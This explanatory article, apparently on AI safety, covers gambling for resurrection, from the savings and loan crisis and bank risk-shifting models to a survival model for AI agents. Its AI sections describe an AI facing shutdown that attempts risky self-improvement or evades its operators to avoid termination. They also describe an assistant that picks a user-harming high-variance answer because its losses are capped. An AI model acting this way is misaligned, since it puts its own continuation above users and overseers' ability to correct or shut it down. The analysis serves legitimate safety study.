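# Gambling for resurrection: risk-taking by agents facing termination, and what it suggests about AI

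## What gambling for resurrection is and why it is asked of AI

Gambling for resurrection is taking a high-variance bet, often with negative expected value overall, because it offers the only chance of escaping termination. Termination is an event that ends an agent's power to act, such as regulators closing a bank, a firm going bankrupt, a leader losing office, or operators shutting down an AI. The idea comes from economics, where it describes banks that keep operating when they owe more than they own. Political scientists later applied it to leaders at war. The idea matters for AI safety because an AI that expects shutdown might accept a risk it would otherwise refuse, such as a change to itself that could alter its goals.

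The behaviour depends on a payoff floor, which is the worst result the decision-maker takes into account. Losses below the floor fall on other people, or the decision-maker ignores them. An agent already at the floor therefore loses nothing by betting.

### A bank with assets of 95 and debts of 100

Suppose a bank has assets worth 95 and owes its creditors 100. If it holds the assets safely until the debts are due, the creditors receive 95 and the owners receive nothing. The owners do not have to cover the missing 5, because limited liability means they can lose at most what they invested. If A is the final value of the assets, the owners' payoff is max(A − 100, 0) and the creditors' payoff is min(A, 100).

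Now suppose the owners can swap the safe assets for a bet that pays 130 with probability 0.2 and 70 otherwise.

| | Final assets | Creditors receive | Owners receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe assets | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| Bet succeeds (probability 0.2) | 130 | 100 | 30 |
| Bet fails (probability 0.8) | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Expected value of the bet | 82 | 76 | 6 |

The bet is worth 13 less than the assets it replaces, so anyone with a claim on the whole 95 would turn it down. The owners gain 6 from it, while the creditors' expected recovery falls by 19. Of that 19, 6 goes to the owners and 13 is lost. Economists use the term risk-shifting for raising the risk of a firm's assets so that owners gain from the upside while creditors bear the downside. Owners of a healthy firm can shift risk too, but it is called gambling for resurrection when the firm will otherwise close.

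The owners barely care how good the bet is. If the chance of success drops from one in five to one in a hundred, the bet is worth only 70.6, but the owners still prefer it because it gives them an expected 0.3, while holding the assets safely gives them nothing. They turn the bet down when they have enough to lose. If the same bank had assets of 120, holding them safely would leave the owners 20. The same swing, up 35 or down 25 at the original one-in-five odds, would leave them an expected 11, so they would refuse it.

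Deposit insurance removes a check on this kind of bet. Lenders with their own money at stake would see their expected recovery fall from 95 to 76, and would try to stop the bet, demand more interest or withdraw. If a government insures the whole 100, depositors can ignore the bet, and the government's expected bill rises from 5 to 24.

### The phrase and its forerunners

The phrase developed in writing on the US savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, used short-term deposits to fund long-term, fixed-rate mortgages. When interest rates rose sharply after 1979, they had to pay depositors more while their old mortgages earned the same. *Thrift Industry Crisis* (Brumbaugh and Carron, 1987) puts the thrifts' average cost of funds at 7 percent in 1978 and more than 11 percent in 1982. Many thrifts became insolvent, and the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance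 Corporation (FSLIC), which insured their deposits, lacked the money to close them all.

Economists described the resulting incentive several years before the phrase appears. Brumbaugh and Carron wrote that the gains from risk went to owners and managers while the losses went to the insurer. The economist Edward Kane gave insolvent thrifts the nickname "zombies" in *Dangers of Capital Forbearance* (1987), which divided the industry into the living and the living dead. Kane (1989), in *How Incentive-Incompatible Deposit-Insurance Funds Fail*, wrote of "endgame gambles by failing clients". In the same year Brumbaugh, Carron and Litan (1989), in *Cleaning Up the Depository Institutions Mess*, described the whole idea without using the phrase, writing that insolvent thrifts had reason to "bet the bank" every day because an extraordinary gain could bring a dead institution back to life. In August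 1989 a Los Angeles Times article, *S&L Regulatory System Still Flawed*, described a one-way gamble: "Heads they win; tails the taxpayers lose."

The earliest use of the full phrase that can be documented is in a conference chapter by a political economist and a political scientist. Romer and Weingast (1991), in *Political Foundations of the Thrift Debacle*, presented their work in May 1990 and published it the following January. They did not coin the phrase, or at least did not claim to. They put it in quotation marks and introduced it as a description that others had already given, so somebody was using it before them, and who that was remains unclear. It also had rivals. Akerlof and Romer (1993), in *Looting*, listed "gambling on resurrection" beside "heads I win, tails I break even" and "fourth-quarter football", the last after the desperate play of a team that is behind near the end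 of a game. (This Romer is Paul; the author of the 1991 chapter is Thomas.)

Downs and Rocke (1994) brought the phrase into political science in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, where they applied it to a head of state who continues a losing war because ending it would mean removal from office.

### What termination means for each agent

For a bank, insolvency and termination are separate events, and gambling happens in the time between them. Kane defines a bank as economically insolvent once the market value of its liabilities exceeds the market value of its assets. An insolvent bank can keep operating until the authorities terminate it by liquidating it, arranging for another institution to take it over, or taking it over themselves.

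In the thrift crisis that interval stretched to years. Regulators measured net worth by their own generous accounting rules. Brumbaugh and Carron reported that in 1982 the industry's net worth was 3.69 percent of assets by the regulators' method and an estimated minus 12.03 percent at market values. FSLIC closures fell from 252 in 1982 to 83 in 1986, while the number of thrifts still open despite being insolvent under ordinary accounting principles rose from 201 to 468. Romer and Weingast blamed Congress for much of the delay. The chairman of the thrifts' regulator told Congress in late 1985 that FSLIC needed another $14–15 billion. Congress provided $10.8 billion nearly two years later, when the estimated size of the problem had reached $50 billion. By 1989 the estimate was $200 billion. Romer and Weingast thought that gambling for resurrection "may well have been largely responsible" for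 the growth, although a collapse in Texas property prices and hard times in farming also contributed.

For an ordinary firm, termination means bankruptcy. Its creditors usually have more power than depositors, and Kane notes that they tend to insist on contract terms that let them demand early repayment or take over an insolvent borrower. These terms give owners less time to gamble.

For a leader, termination means removal from office by an election, a coup or a party revolt. No limited liability law applies, but the leader's personal losses may still have a floor. If the leader expects nothing worse than losing office, the further harm from a longer war falls on soldiers and citizens. The floor is lower for leaders who expect prison or death after a defeat.

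For an AI, termination means that its operators shut it down and do not intend to run it again. Replacement by a newer model counts as termination for the older one, but a temporary pause does not. The difference between termination and a pause is less clear for an AI than for a bank, because operators can store a copy of the AI and run it later. An AI that expected its operators to restart it would have less reason to gamble. Like a thrift, an AI can gamble only if it can still affect the outcome after it learns that shutdown is likely.

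### Self-improvement, value drift and the question about AI

Self-improvement means an AI making itself more capable, or making a more capable successor meant to carry on its goals. The AI might retrain itself, rewrite the software around it, or build a new system and hand over its work. People who worry about rapid AI progress often assume that a capable AI would want to do this, since greater capability helps with almost any goal.

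The law professor Peter Salib has argued that capable AIs might be reluctant to improve themselves, because doing so could change their goals. An unintended change of this kind is called value drift. Developers shape an AI's goals indirectly, through training, and cannot simply write them in and check that they took hold. An AI that trained its own successor could face the same difficulty. For example, an AI with the goal of reducing a city's electricity use might build a more capable successor whose goal is low meter readings. The first AI would have a reason to avoid this, known as goal preservation, because a successor with other goals would not pursue its present ones.

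An AI that expects to keep running can pursue its goals as it is, and a risky change to itself would put that at stake. If it expects its operators to shut it down, keeping its goals intact may achieve very little, because soon nothing will be acting on them. A change that carries a large risk of value drift could then look better than no change. This raises the question of whether an AI that would normally avoid such a change would accept it under threat of shutdown. If it would, the designers of a policy of shutting down AIs that seem dangerous need to consider that the threat itself could push a cautious system into a risky step.

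An AI that improves itself under threat of shutdown resembles the bank only if two conditions hold. First, self-improvement must offer a real chance of escaping termination, perhaps because the stronger AI could evade its operators or would perform well enough for them to keep it. Second, the worst outcome of trying must be no worse for the AI, or not much worse, than being shut down. The resemblance is weaker on this second condition. The law limits how much a bank's owners can lose, but nothing similar limits how bad an outcome can be for an AI whose goals concern the state of the world. The electricity-saving AI would prefer no successor to one that wasted electricity, so a failed bet could be worse for it than shutdown.

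### Looting and recklessness

Akerlof and Romer objected that gambling did not explain much of what the thrifts had done. Owners who hoped for a winning bet would at least try to pick loans that might pay. But many thrifts kept no proper records of their loans, did not verify what borrowers told them, and in some cases did not require an application. Akerlof and Romer's explanation was looting, in which owners extract money from a firm they expect to fail.

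In their simplest version, V is the true net worth of a firm, and M is the most its owners can pay themselves before anyone stops them. A government lends to the firm, or guarantees its debts, without limit. If M is less than V, the owners do best by running the firm well. If M is greater than V, they borrow enough to pay themselves M and let the firm default. Since the government will bear the loss, they no longer care whether the firm's investments are any good, and they choose whichever assets let them take out the most now. The owners of a solvent firm can have this incentive as easily as those of an insolvent one, so they may choose to bankrupt a firm that could have paid its debts.

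The bank with assets of 95 shows the difference. Suppose lax accounting lets its owners borrow another 8 from insured depositors and pay it to themselves as a dividend. They receive 8 for certain, more than the expected 6 from the bet, and they keep it even if the bank fails, whereas the bet pays them only if the bank survives. Akerlof and Romer thought risky strategies were "only for the timid" where owners could loot with little fear of prosecution.

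Benjamin Friedman had raised a similar worry in his published comment on the article by Brumbaugh and colleagues. He pointed to owners who took money out of their thrifts through perks and bonuses (one closed Texas institution reportedly had five jets) and asked whether models built on good and bad loans missed half the problem. The losses in the thrift crisis are a poor measure of how much gambling went on, because an unknown share came from theft or something close to it.

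Gambling for resurrection also differs from recklessness, because the agent would refuse the same bet if it were not under threat. A reckless agent takes bad bets whether or not anything threatens it, out of overconfidence, poor judgement or a taste for risk. A single disastrous bet by a failing bank, or by an AI that has learned it will be shut down, is not enough to tell which of the two it was. We would also need to know what the same agent, or a very similar one, does when it expects to survive.

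### Why the kinds of evidence must be kept apart

A model can show that a threatened agent has a reason to gamble, given assumptions about what the agent wants and who bears the losses, but not that real agents act on that reason. Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2019), in *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?*, examined US commercial banks in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014 and found that distressed banks on average reduced their risk and their borrowing. In conference slides that year, Ben-David and colleagues noted that economists had used the phrase "for decades" to name a common view in their field. The incentive in the 95/100 example may be real but outweighed by others. Managers have reputations to protect, and regulators intervene. Owners may also hope to keep the bank's continuation value, which is what an agent expects to gain in future if it survives (bankers call it franchise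 or charter value).

Cause and effect are harder to separate in records of past behaviour than in models. Brumbaugh and colleagues found that in 1982 solvent and insolvent thrifts both held 1.2 percent of their assets in direct investments, such as ownership stakes in property projects. By 1987 the solvent thrifts held 2.2 percent and the insolvent ones 4.4 percent. Brumbaugh and colleagues concluded that owners of well-capitalized thrifts had held back because they had something to lose. That may be right, but the figures would look much the same if risky investments had made some thrifts insolvent. The insolvent thrifts also held fewer junk bonds than the solvent ones, 0.2 percent against 1.1, which is odd if they were looking for long shots wherever they could find them.

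Experiments can separate cause from effect because the experimenter decides who faces the threat, but their stakes are small and their settings artificial. When a test tells an AI model that it is about to be replaced, the model may also not treat the threat as real, or may reproduce behaviour it learned from stories about AI. These findings cannot simply be combined. For example, evidence that banks gamble because the law caps their owners' losses applies to an AI only to the extent that something also caps the losses the AI takes into account.

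## Models of when a threatened agent gambles and when it plays safe

The bank with assets of 95 and debts of 100 could make only one bet and had no future beyond the day its debts fell due. Economists have built models without those restrictions. The earliest treat the owners' stake as an option.

### Equity as a call option, deposit insurance as a put option

A call option is the right to buy something at a fixed price on a set date. The owners of a firm that owes 100 hold something very similar, because when the debts fall due they can either pay the creditors and keep the assets or walk away. If the assets are worth A at that point, the owners' payoff is max(A − 100, 0), the same as for a call option on the assets with a price of 100. The economist Robert Merton (1973) used this similarity in *On the pricing of corporate debt* to work out what a firm's debt should be worth. In an interview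 for CFA Magazine's *Model Mind* (2004), he called indebted equity and a call option "isomorphic", the mathematical term for having the same structure.

Deposit insurance in effect gives a bank a put option, which is the right to sell something at a fixed price. If the bank owes depositors 100 and its assets end up worth 70, the insurer takes the assets and pays the depositors in full, losing 30. The result is the same as if the bank had sold the insurer its assets for 100. If the assets end up worth A, the insurer loses max(100 − A, 0). Merton (1977), in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees*, valued this guarantee with the formula that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973, which estimates an option's value from the value and volatility of the underlying asset, among other inputs. The Kansas City Fed's *A Method for Estimating the Price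 of Stablecoin Insurance* has since extended Merton's method to stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value.

The two options fit together. Whatever the assets turn out to be worth,

max(A − 100, 0) = A − 100 + max(100 − A, 0).

Equity therefore equals assets minus debts plus what the insurer pays. In expected values, the safe assets give the owners 95 − 100 + 5 = 0, and the bet gives them 82 − 100 + 24 = 6.

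### Why variance alone pays near insolvency

That bet lowers the expected value of the assets and also spreads the possible outcomes more widely. To isolate the effect of the spread, suppose the bank can choose assets that end up at either 95 + s or 95 − s, with equal probability. Their expected value is 95 for every s. The owners receive nothing while s is 5 or less, because even the good outcome leaves nothing after the debts are paid. For larger s, their expected payoff is (s − 5)/2, which is 5 when s is 15 and 15 when s is 35. Their payoff rises with s in the good outcome and stays at zero in the bad one.

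The owners of a bank with assets of 200 gain nothing from the same swings. They expect 100 whether the swing is 15 or 35, because even the worst outcome leaves enough to cover the debts and the owners bear any loss themselves.

The Black–Scholes formula gives a similar result when asset values can vary continuously. Suppose the debts of 100 fall due in a year and the interest rate is zero. For the bank with assets of 95, the equity is worth about 1.9 if the assets have a yearly volatility of 10 percent, and about 9.3 if volatility is 30 percent. For the bank with assets of 200, the same increase in volatility adds only about 0.15 to equity that is already worth 100. Even at the lower volatility, the insolvent bank's equity is worth more than zero, so its owners have a reason to resist early closure.

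### Risk-shifting by owners who borrow first and choose later

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, asked why large firms are not each owned by one person who invests very little and borrows heavily. They answered that nobody would lend $100 million to an entrepreneur who had put in $10,000, because he would have a strong incentive to pick investments with a very high payoff and a very low chance of success. They compared him to someone playing poker with borrowed money who can lose only a small stake of his own.

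In their model, an owner-manager chooses between two investments that cost the same and have the same expected payoff but differ in variance. If he chooses before he borrows, he has no reason to prefer either. If he borrows first, he can promise to make the safer investment, sell bonds at a price based on that promise, and then make the riskier one. The firm's total value stays the same, so the equity gains exactly what the bonds lose.

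The owner may switch even when the riskier investment is worse. Let V be the value of the firm, B the value of its bonds and S the value of its equity, with subscript 1 for the steady investment and 2 for the risky one. Since S = V − B,

S₂ − S₁ = (B₁ − B₂) − (V₁ − V₂).

The owners gain whenever the creditors lose more than the firm does. In the 95/100 example, the creditors lose 19 and the firm loses 13, so the owners gain 6.

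Creditors who foresee this will assume that the owner will take the riskier investment, and will pay only B₂ for the bonds. The owner then raises less money and bears the loss of V₁ − V₂ himself. He would be better off if he could commit to the safer investment in advance, and Jensen and Meckling partly explain contract terms that limit dividends and further borrowing in this way. Such terms can never rule out every risky choice. To do so, they would have to cover most of the firm's operations, and the creditors would more or less be running it.

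Insured depositors have little reason to do any of this. The price of a bond also does not protect creditors who bought it when the firm was healthy and did not foresee its later trouble.

Economists disagreed from the start about how much risk-shifting matters in practice. Eugene Fama and Merton Miller had published a numerical example of the same conflict in 1972, but thought it was probably unimportant, because investments that add to a firm's value generally make its debts safer too. Jensen and Meckling replied that this was an empirical question. They also cautioned that the option formulas do not strictly apply. The formulas take the value of the firm's assets as given, but if debt changes what the owner chooses, that value depends on how much the firm owes.

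### Adding the value of survival

In these models the owners' interest ends when the debts fall due. If the bank survives, its owners also keep its continuation value, C. For a head of state fighting a losing war, C would be the value of staying in office.

Consider again the bet that pays 130 with probability 0.2. If it succeeds, the owners receive 30 and still have a working bank, so the bet is worth 0.2(30 + C) to them. Now suppose that the bank might also survive by holding its safe assets, perhaps because regulators wait and property prices recover, or because an investor puts in new money. Call the probability of this r. The owners would receive nothing immediately but would keep the bank's future, so playing safe is worth rC. They gamble if

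0.2(30 + C) > rC, which is the same as 6 > (r − 0.2)C.

| Chance that safe play saves the bank (r) | Owners gamble when C is |
|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | any value |
| 0.3 | below 60 |
| 0.5 | below 20 |
| 1 | below 7.5 |

Owners with a future to protect also become choosier about bets. If r is 0.5, they would take the version with a 1% chance of success only if C were below about 0.6.

The advantage of betting over playing safe is 6 + (0.2 − r)C. A more valuable future makes an agent less inclined to bet only when r is above 0.2, because playing safe is then the likelier way to keep that future. When r is below 0.2, the advantage of betting grows as C grows. For example, if regulators are certain to close the bank unless the bet succeeds (r = 0), owners whose future is worth 100 gain 26 by betting, while owners whose future is worth nothing gain only 6.

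### How competition and capital rules change a bank's future

The economist Michael Keeley argued in 1990 that something like this had happened to American banks. In *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000) write that he found a direct relationship between reforms that increased competition, falling franchise value at banks, and rising bank failures during the 1980s.

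They use their own model to explain why competition might have this effect. In each period a bank takes deposits and invests them either prudently or in a gamble that has a lower expected return but pays more if it succeeds. At the end of the period a regulator closes any bank that cannot repay its depositors. The owners invest prudently as long as the extra profit they expect from gambling this period is no more than the probability that the gamble fails times the value of the future they would forfeit. The condition on C is the same rule with r set to 1. The extra profit is 6 and the probability of failure is 0.8, so the owners play safe if 0.8C is at least 6.

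Competition for deposits can lead a bank to gamble, as an invented example shows. Suppose a bank with no capital of its own holds 100 in deposits, which grows to 110 if invested prudently, while a gamble returns 120 or 80 with equal probability. The owners value a profit next period at 90 percent of the same profit now. If the bank must pay depositors 104, prudent investment earns 6 per period, and the profits of all later periods are worth 54 today. Gambling earns an expected 8 this period, which is 2 more, but carries an even chance of losing the 54, an expected loss of 27, so the owners play safe. If rivals bid up the payment to 109.5, prudent investment earns only 0.5 per period and later profits are worth 4.5. Gambling now earns an expected 5.25, which is 4.75 more, against an expected loss of 2.25, so the owners gamble. With these numbers, they prefer to gamble at any payment above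 109.

Regulators usually try to discourage gambling through capital requirements, which make owners put more of their own money into the bank. In this model, owners with more capital in the bank lose more if a gamble fails, which discourages gambling. But capital costs the bank more than it earns in prudent investments, so a higher requirement also reduces the future profits that owners would lose if the bank failed, which encourages gambling. Hellmann and colleagues show that if owners care enough about the future, the second effect is larger and a higher requirement makes gambling more attractive.

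Hellmann and colleagues proposed adding ceilings on the interest that banks may pay depositors, which would leave banks with profits worth protecting. The United States had such ceilings under Regulation Q and abolished them before the thrift crisis. Hellmann and colleagues accept that ceilings also have a drawback, since banks that cannot compete on interest compete by giving away toasters and opening extra branches.

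No bank in this model gambles for resurrection in the strict sense, as Hellmann and colleagues point out. The regulator always discovers insolvency at the end of the period and acts at once, so no insolvent bank is left to gamble. The model explains why solvent banks take bets that might ruin them, so it fits the years before a crisis better than it fits thrifts that stayed open for years after becoming insolvent.

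Most of this theory suggests that banks take more risk as their capital falls. In one model in Kazemi Manesh's *Essays in Banking Regulation* (2011), risk instead rises, falls and rises again. The bank keeps its loans safe by monitoring them, which takes effort. When capital falls to a middling level, the bank stops monitoring because the effort outweighs the loss it expects to avoid. With still less capital, it returns to safer lending to improve its chances while ordinary success can still save it. In extreme distress, when only a risky investment can save it, it takes more risk again. This pattern disappears when the model has more than one period and failure means bankruptcy, so it may not matter much for real banks. Kazemi Manesh also found that a distressed bank may not switch to riskier assets if changing its portfolio is expensive.

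### A survival model for AI agents

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) models AI agents that work for a person and have to stop when a resource, such as money or the user's patience, runs out. The agent acts for up to a fixed number of rounds. Each action brings an uncertain reward R, which can be negative, and the agent adds it to its budget b. If the budget falls to zero, the agent stops and collects nothing more.

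The budget cannot go below zero, so the agent never counts a loss larger than what it has left. The reward it counts is

max(−b, R).

If the agent has a budget of 10, a loss of 100 counts as a loss of 10, because the rule for stopping it sets its lowest payoff at a budget of zero. No law limits the agent's liability, but this rule has the same effect.

The value to the agent of having budget b in round t is then

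v_t(b) = E[max(−b, R)] + Σ P(b′ | b) v_{t+1}(b′),

where E means the expected value and the sum runs over every positive budget b′ that the agent might have in the next round. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call the expected reward for the current round the limited liability term. It encourages risk, because it cuts off large losses. The sum is the survival term. It counts future rewards only if the agent is still running to collect them, so it encourages caution. It does the work that C does for the bank.

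The agent has no taste for risk as such and simply maximises its expected total reward. The stopping rule alone makes it behave in three different ways:

- With a large budget, it chooses the action with the highest expected reward. The budget it needs for this becomes smaller as fewer rounds remain.
- With a small budget and many rounds left, it chooses the action most likely to keep it running, even if another action has a higher expected reward.
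- With a small budget and few rounds left, it chooses the action with the best upside, taking account of how likely a good outcome is but not of how bad the bad outcomes are.

The proofs give conditions that guarantee each kind of behaviour, but an agent may also show it when those conditions fail.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues illustrate the model with an AI assistant whose budget is a user's satisfaction. The assistant can ask a vague question, which always earns 1. A moderate answer earns 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 20 otherwise, for an average of 7. A very detailed answer earns 10 with probability 0.95 and loses 100 otherwise, for an average of 4.5. The moderate answer is therefore best for the user. But with one round left and satisfaction at 10, the assistant can lose at most 10, so the three actions are worth 1, 8 and 9 to it, and it gives the detailed answer. It would do the same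 in the final round at any satisfaction level below 50. With a low budget and a long conversation ahead, it would instead ask vague questions to build up satisfaction slowly, which also serves the user badly.

### The coin game, worked backwards

In one of their examples, which is small enough to solve by hand, a player starts with $1 and plays three rounds. In each round the player tosses either a silver coin, which always pays $1, or a gold coin, which wins or loses $10 with equal probability. A player who runs out of money has to stop. The gold coin has an average payoff of zero, so a player who had to pay every loss in full would never choose it.

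Backward induction solves the game by working out the best choice in the last round, then using that answer to find the best choice in the round before. The table gives the expected final budget for each choice, assuming the best play afterwards.

| Round | Budget | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 3 | $3 | 4 | 6.5 |
| 3 | $12 | 13 | 12 |
| 3 | $21 | 22 | 21 |
| 2 | $2 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
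| 2 | $11 | 13 | 13.75 |
| 1 | $1 | 6.5 | 6.875 |

In the last round, a player with a budget b of $10 or less expects (b + 10)/2 from gold and b + 1 from silver, so gold is better below $8. A player who tossed silver in round one has $2 in round two, and the two coins are then equally good. Silver leads to $3 and a last gamble worth $6.50. Gold gives an even chance of ruin or $12, which a last silver toss raises to $13, so it is also worth $6.50. A player who won with gold in round one has $11 and should toss gold again. Winning leads to $21 and then $22, while losing leaves $1 and a last gamble worth $5.50, so gold averages $13.75, compared with $13 for two silver tosses. Gold is therefore the better choice in round one, because it is worth half of $13.75, or $6.875, and silver is worth $6.50.

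A player who follows this strategy ends up with nothing in 62.5 percent of games. If someone else had to cover the player's debts, the expected final balance, including those debts, would be $1.25, compared with a certain $4 from three silver tosses.

With ten rounds, silver is the better start. Tossing it every time leads to $11. Gold gives an even chance of having $11 with nine rounds left, a position worth $20, so starting with gold is worth $10. The two starts are equally good with eight rounds, and silver is better in any longer game. Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave the three-round and ten-round games to several language models, and some switched from gold in the shorter game to silver in the longer one, as the theory predicts.

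A longer game favours caution here because silver is a safe way to survive. Suppose silver cost $1 per toss instead of paying $1. A player with $1 would go bankrupt by choosing it, so only gold would offer a chance of survival, and more rounds would make gold more valuable. The same happened to the bank when r fell below 0.2. An AI that expected its operators to shut it down whatever it did would be in that player's position. Making it care about a longer future would not make it cautious.

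### Why a bigger penalty does not help

In this model, once the penalty for the bad outcome exceeds the agent's budget, raising it further does not discourage gambling. A player with $1 loses $1 whether the gold coin's bad side costs $10 or $10,000.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose rewarding a safer action instead. They assume that the person setting the rewards sees only outcomes and budgets, so the bonus must go to an outcome that the unwanted action can never produce. This is easy in the coin game, because only silver produces a gain of $1. To keep a player with $1 away from gold in the final round, the silver payment would have to exceed $4.50.

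A bonus is harder to design for the AI assistant. The detailed answer and the moderate answer can both satisfy the user, so a bonus for satisfaction would reward both. A bonus for the neutral outcome works, because only the vague question leads to it. With satisfaction at 10 and one round left, this bonus would have to exceed 8, but that would also make the vague question more attractive than the moderate answer, which was the best choice for the user. If every action could lead to the same harmful outcome, no bonus could guarantee that the agent avoids it.

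Making the agent plan further ahead also helps when it gambles only because it ignores later rounds that its user cares about. Jarne Ornia and colleagues estimate that the number of extra rounds needed increases with the value at stake and decreases with the safer action's survival advantage. In the assistant example, the agent stops choosing the risky action once it plans somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds ahead. Planning further ahead takes more computation, and an agent that plans over many rounds with a small budget may become too cautious to be useful.

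### What the survival model assumes

Jarne Ornia and colleagues describe their simplifying assumptions as heavy. The main ones are:

- The agent has a single resource, and termination happens only when that resource runs out.
- Rewards and the budget are in the same units, so doing well at the task automatically helps the agent survive.
- The agent knows the probability and reward of every outcome and does not have to learn them.
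- The numbers of possible actions, outcomes and rounds are finite.
- The agent reasons perfectly and always chooses the action with the highest value.
- Nothing that happens after termination matters to the agent.

The gambling depends mostly on the assumption that the agent doesn't care about losses that remain after its termination. If the player of the coin game cared about the debts left behind, gold would be worth nothing on average and silver would always be better. The assumption is roughly true of a bank's owners. It would also be true of an AI that cared only about rewards it collected while running, but not of one whose goals concern the state of the world.

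## What banks near insolvency have done

In the 1980s, many savings and loan associations were insolvent but stayed open for years with insured deposits. They therefore met most of the conditions under which these models predict gambling. Much of the evidence that failing banks gamble comes from that crisis, as Ben-David and colleagues point out. Later studies of commercial banks, in the United States and elsewhere, have produced conflicting results.

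### The savings and loan crisis

Congress gave thrifts more room to take risks while many of them were insolvent. In 1980 it raised the limit on deposit insurance from $40,000 to $100,000, and in 1982 it let thrifts lend much more against commercial property. An insolvent thrift could now keep growing as long as it could attract insured deposits. Brumbaugh and colleagues found that by 1987, direct investments made up a larger share of assets at insolvent thrifts than at solvent ones.

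*How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2020) quotes the economists George Benston and George Kaufman, who argued that insolvent thrifts paid above-market rates to attract deposits and charged below-market rates on loans. This made it hard for solvent competitors to earn a profit, so it may have weakened their reasons for caution too. The high deposit rates fit gambling well, but the low loan rates fit it less well, because an owner who needs a large gain should want to charge risky borrowers more. Low loan rates make more sense for an owner who wants the thrift to grow quickly and plans to take money out along the way, as in looting.

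In August 1989 Congress abolished FSLIC and created the Resolution Trust Corporation to close or sell failed thrifts. Curry and Shibut (2000), in *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*, counted 1,043 thrifts that failed between 1986 and 1995, with assets of more than $500 billion. They put the total cost at about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid about $124 billion. These totals include losses from gambling, looting and falling property prices, as well as the damage that rising interest rates had done by 1982, before most of the risky lending began.

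*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2020) uses a natural experiment from the crisis. In 1983 the office that supervised thrifts in Texas and several neighbouring states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff stayed behind. Examinations became less frequent, and thrifts in the district took more risk and failed more often than comparable thrifts elsewhere. Falling prices alone would not explain this difference, so some of the failures can be traced to risks that the thrifts chose. Gambling for resurrection also requires that the insolvent thrifts took the extra risk, which the study does not show.

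### Distressed commercial banks from 1985 to 2014

Ben-David and colleagues looked for gambling in a much larger group. They used the quarterly reports that US commercial banks must file, covering 15,915 banks in 1985–1994 and 8,131 in 2005–2014. Both periods include a wave of failures, and regulation became much stricter between them. The data leave out thrifts, so the study covers the years of the savings and loan crisis but not the institutions at its centre.

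They classify a bank as distressed in a given quarter if it ranks in the bottom tenth on two measures at once. One is its equity ratio, meaning equity as a share of assets according to its accounts. The other is its Z-score, which they calculate over four quarters:

Z = (average return on assets + equity ratio) / standard deviation of return on assets.

The Z-score estimates how many standard deviations of loss would wipe out a bank's equity. For example, a bank with an equity ratio of 5 percent, an average return of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 percent has a Z-score of 10. In 1985–1994, a bank counted as distressed if its equity ratio was below 6.03 percent and its Z-score was below 17.8. For 2005–2014, the limits were 7.65 percent and 31.0. About 4 percent of the quarterly observations in the earlier period and 3 percent in the later one met both conditions.

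Banks that met the definition of distress were indeed in trouble. About 2 percent of all banks in the data failed within three years. Distressed banks were 21.2 percentage points more likely to fail within three years in 1985–1994, and 22.6 points more likely in 2005–2014.

To see what these banks did next, Ben-David and colleagues estimated an equation of this form for each outcome:

change over the next year = a + bD + c(D × Crisis) + controls.

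D is 1 for a distressed bank and 0 for any other. Crisis is 1 in the years with the most failures, 1988–1990 and 2009–2011. The coefficient b measures how distressed banks differed from other banks in ordinary years, and b + c measures how they differed in crisis years. The controls include bank size, reliance on deposits, local unemployment, the state and the quarter. Controlling for the quarter keeps nationwide changes, such as a change in interest rates, from affecting the comparison.

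The equity ratio at these banks rose over the following year, by about 0.8 percentage points more than at other banks, whereas owners who wanted to gamble with creditors' money would have let it fall. The change was large, since these banks' equity ratios averaged 4.3 percent in the earlier period and 5.7 percent in the later one. They were also losing about 7 percent of their equity every quarter, so the ratio would have dropped if they had done nothing.

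Part of the rise came from distressed banks shrinking. The table compares their change in size over the following year with that of other banks.

| | 1985–1994 | 2009–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | −8.3% | −10.2% |
| Loans | −8.9% | −9.5% |
| Branches | −3.4% | −5.9% |
| Employees | −7.1% | −7.4% |
| Total salaries | −8.8% | −10.8% |

Assets fell by similar amounts in the calmer years of 2005–2014. Deposits fell by about 9 percent in both 1985–1994 and 2005–2014, while other debts fell by 18.5 percent in the first period and 20.6 percent in the second. Distressed banks also paid slightly lower deposit rates than other banks, whereas Benston and Kaufman described the opposite among thrifts.

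The rest of the rise came from owners, who took out less money and put some in. Dividends fell by 25.5 percent in 1985–1994 and 30.5 percent in 2005–2014, compared with other banks, while common stock rose by 1.9 percent and 2.7 percent. Much of the new equity came from parent companies. Regulators could order dividend cuts, so the cuts were not always voluntary. The new equity is harder to reconcile with gambling, because when owners add money to a distressed bank, its debts become safer and part of the benefit goes to creditors and the insurer.

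Distressed banks raised less equity during the crisis of 2009–2011. Among those that received no money from the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), through which the government bought shares in banks, the equity ratio rose by only about 0.3 points more than at other banks. For those that did receive TARP money, the difference was again about 0.8 points.

The measures of risk mostly improved as well. The average Z-score more than doubled in 1985–1994, and earnings became steadier in both periods. The share of loans that borrowers were repaying on time rose by about half a percentage point in 1985–1994 but did not clearly change in 2005–2014. Ben-David and colleagues also found a decline in loans to the banks' own executives, which could hide risk from the usual measures.

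The risk measures are weaker evidence than the changes in size and equity. A bank enters the distressed group partly because its earnings swung widely over the previous four quarters. Its Z-score a year later is based on four new quarters, so it would tend to improve even if the managers did nothing. A similar rebound could affect the other results, but when Ben-David and colleagues measured changes in the 2005–2014 balance sheets against each bank's previous five-year average, the banks appeared to cut back even more. When they defined distress by the market value of equity, which they could do only for publicly traded banks, the equity ratio still rose, but the increase was no longer statistically significant.

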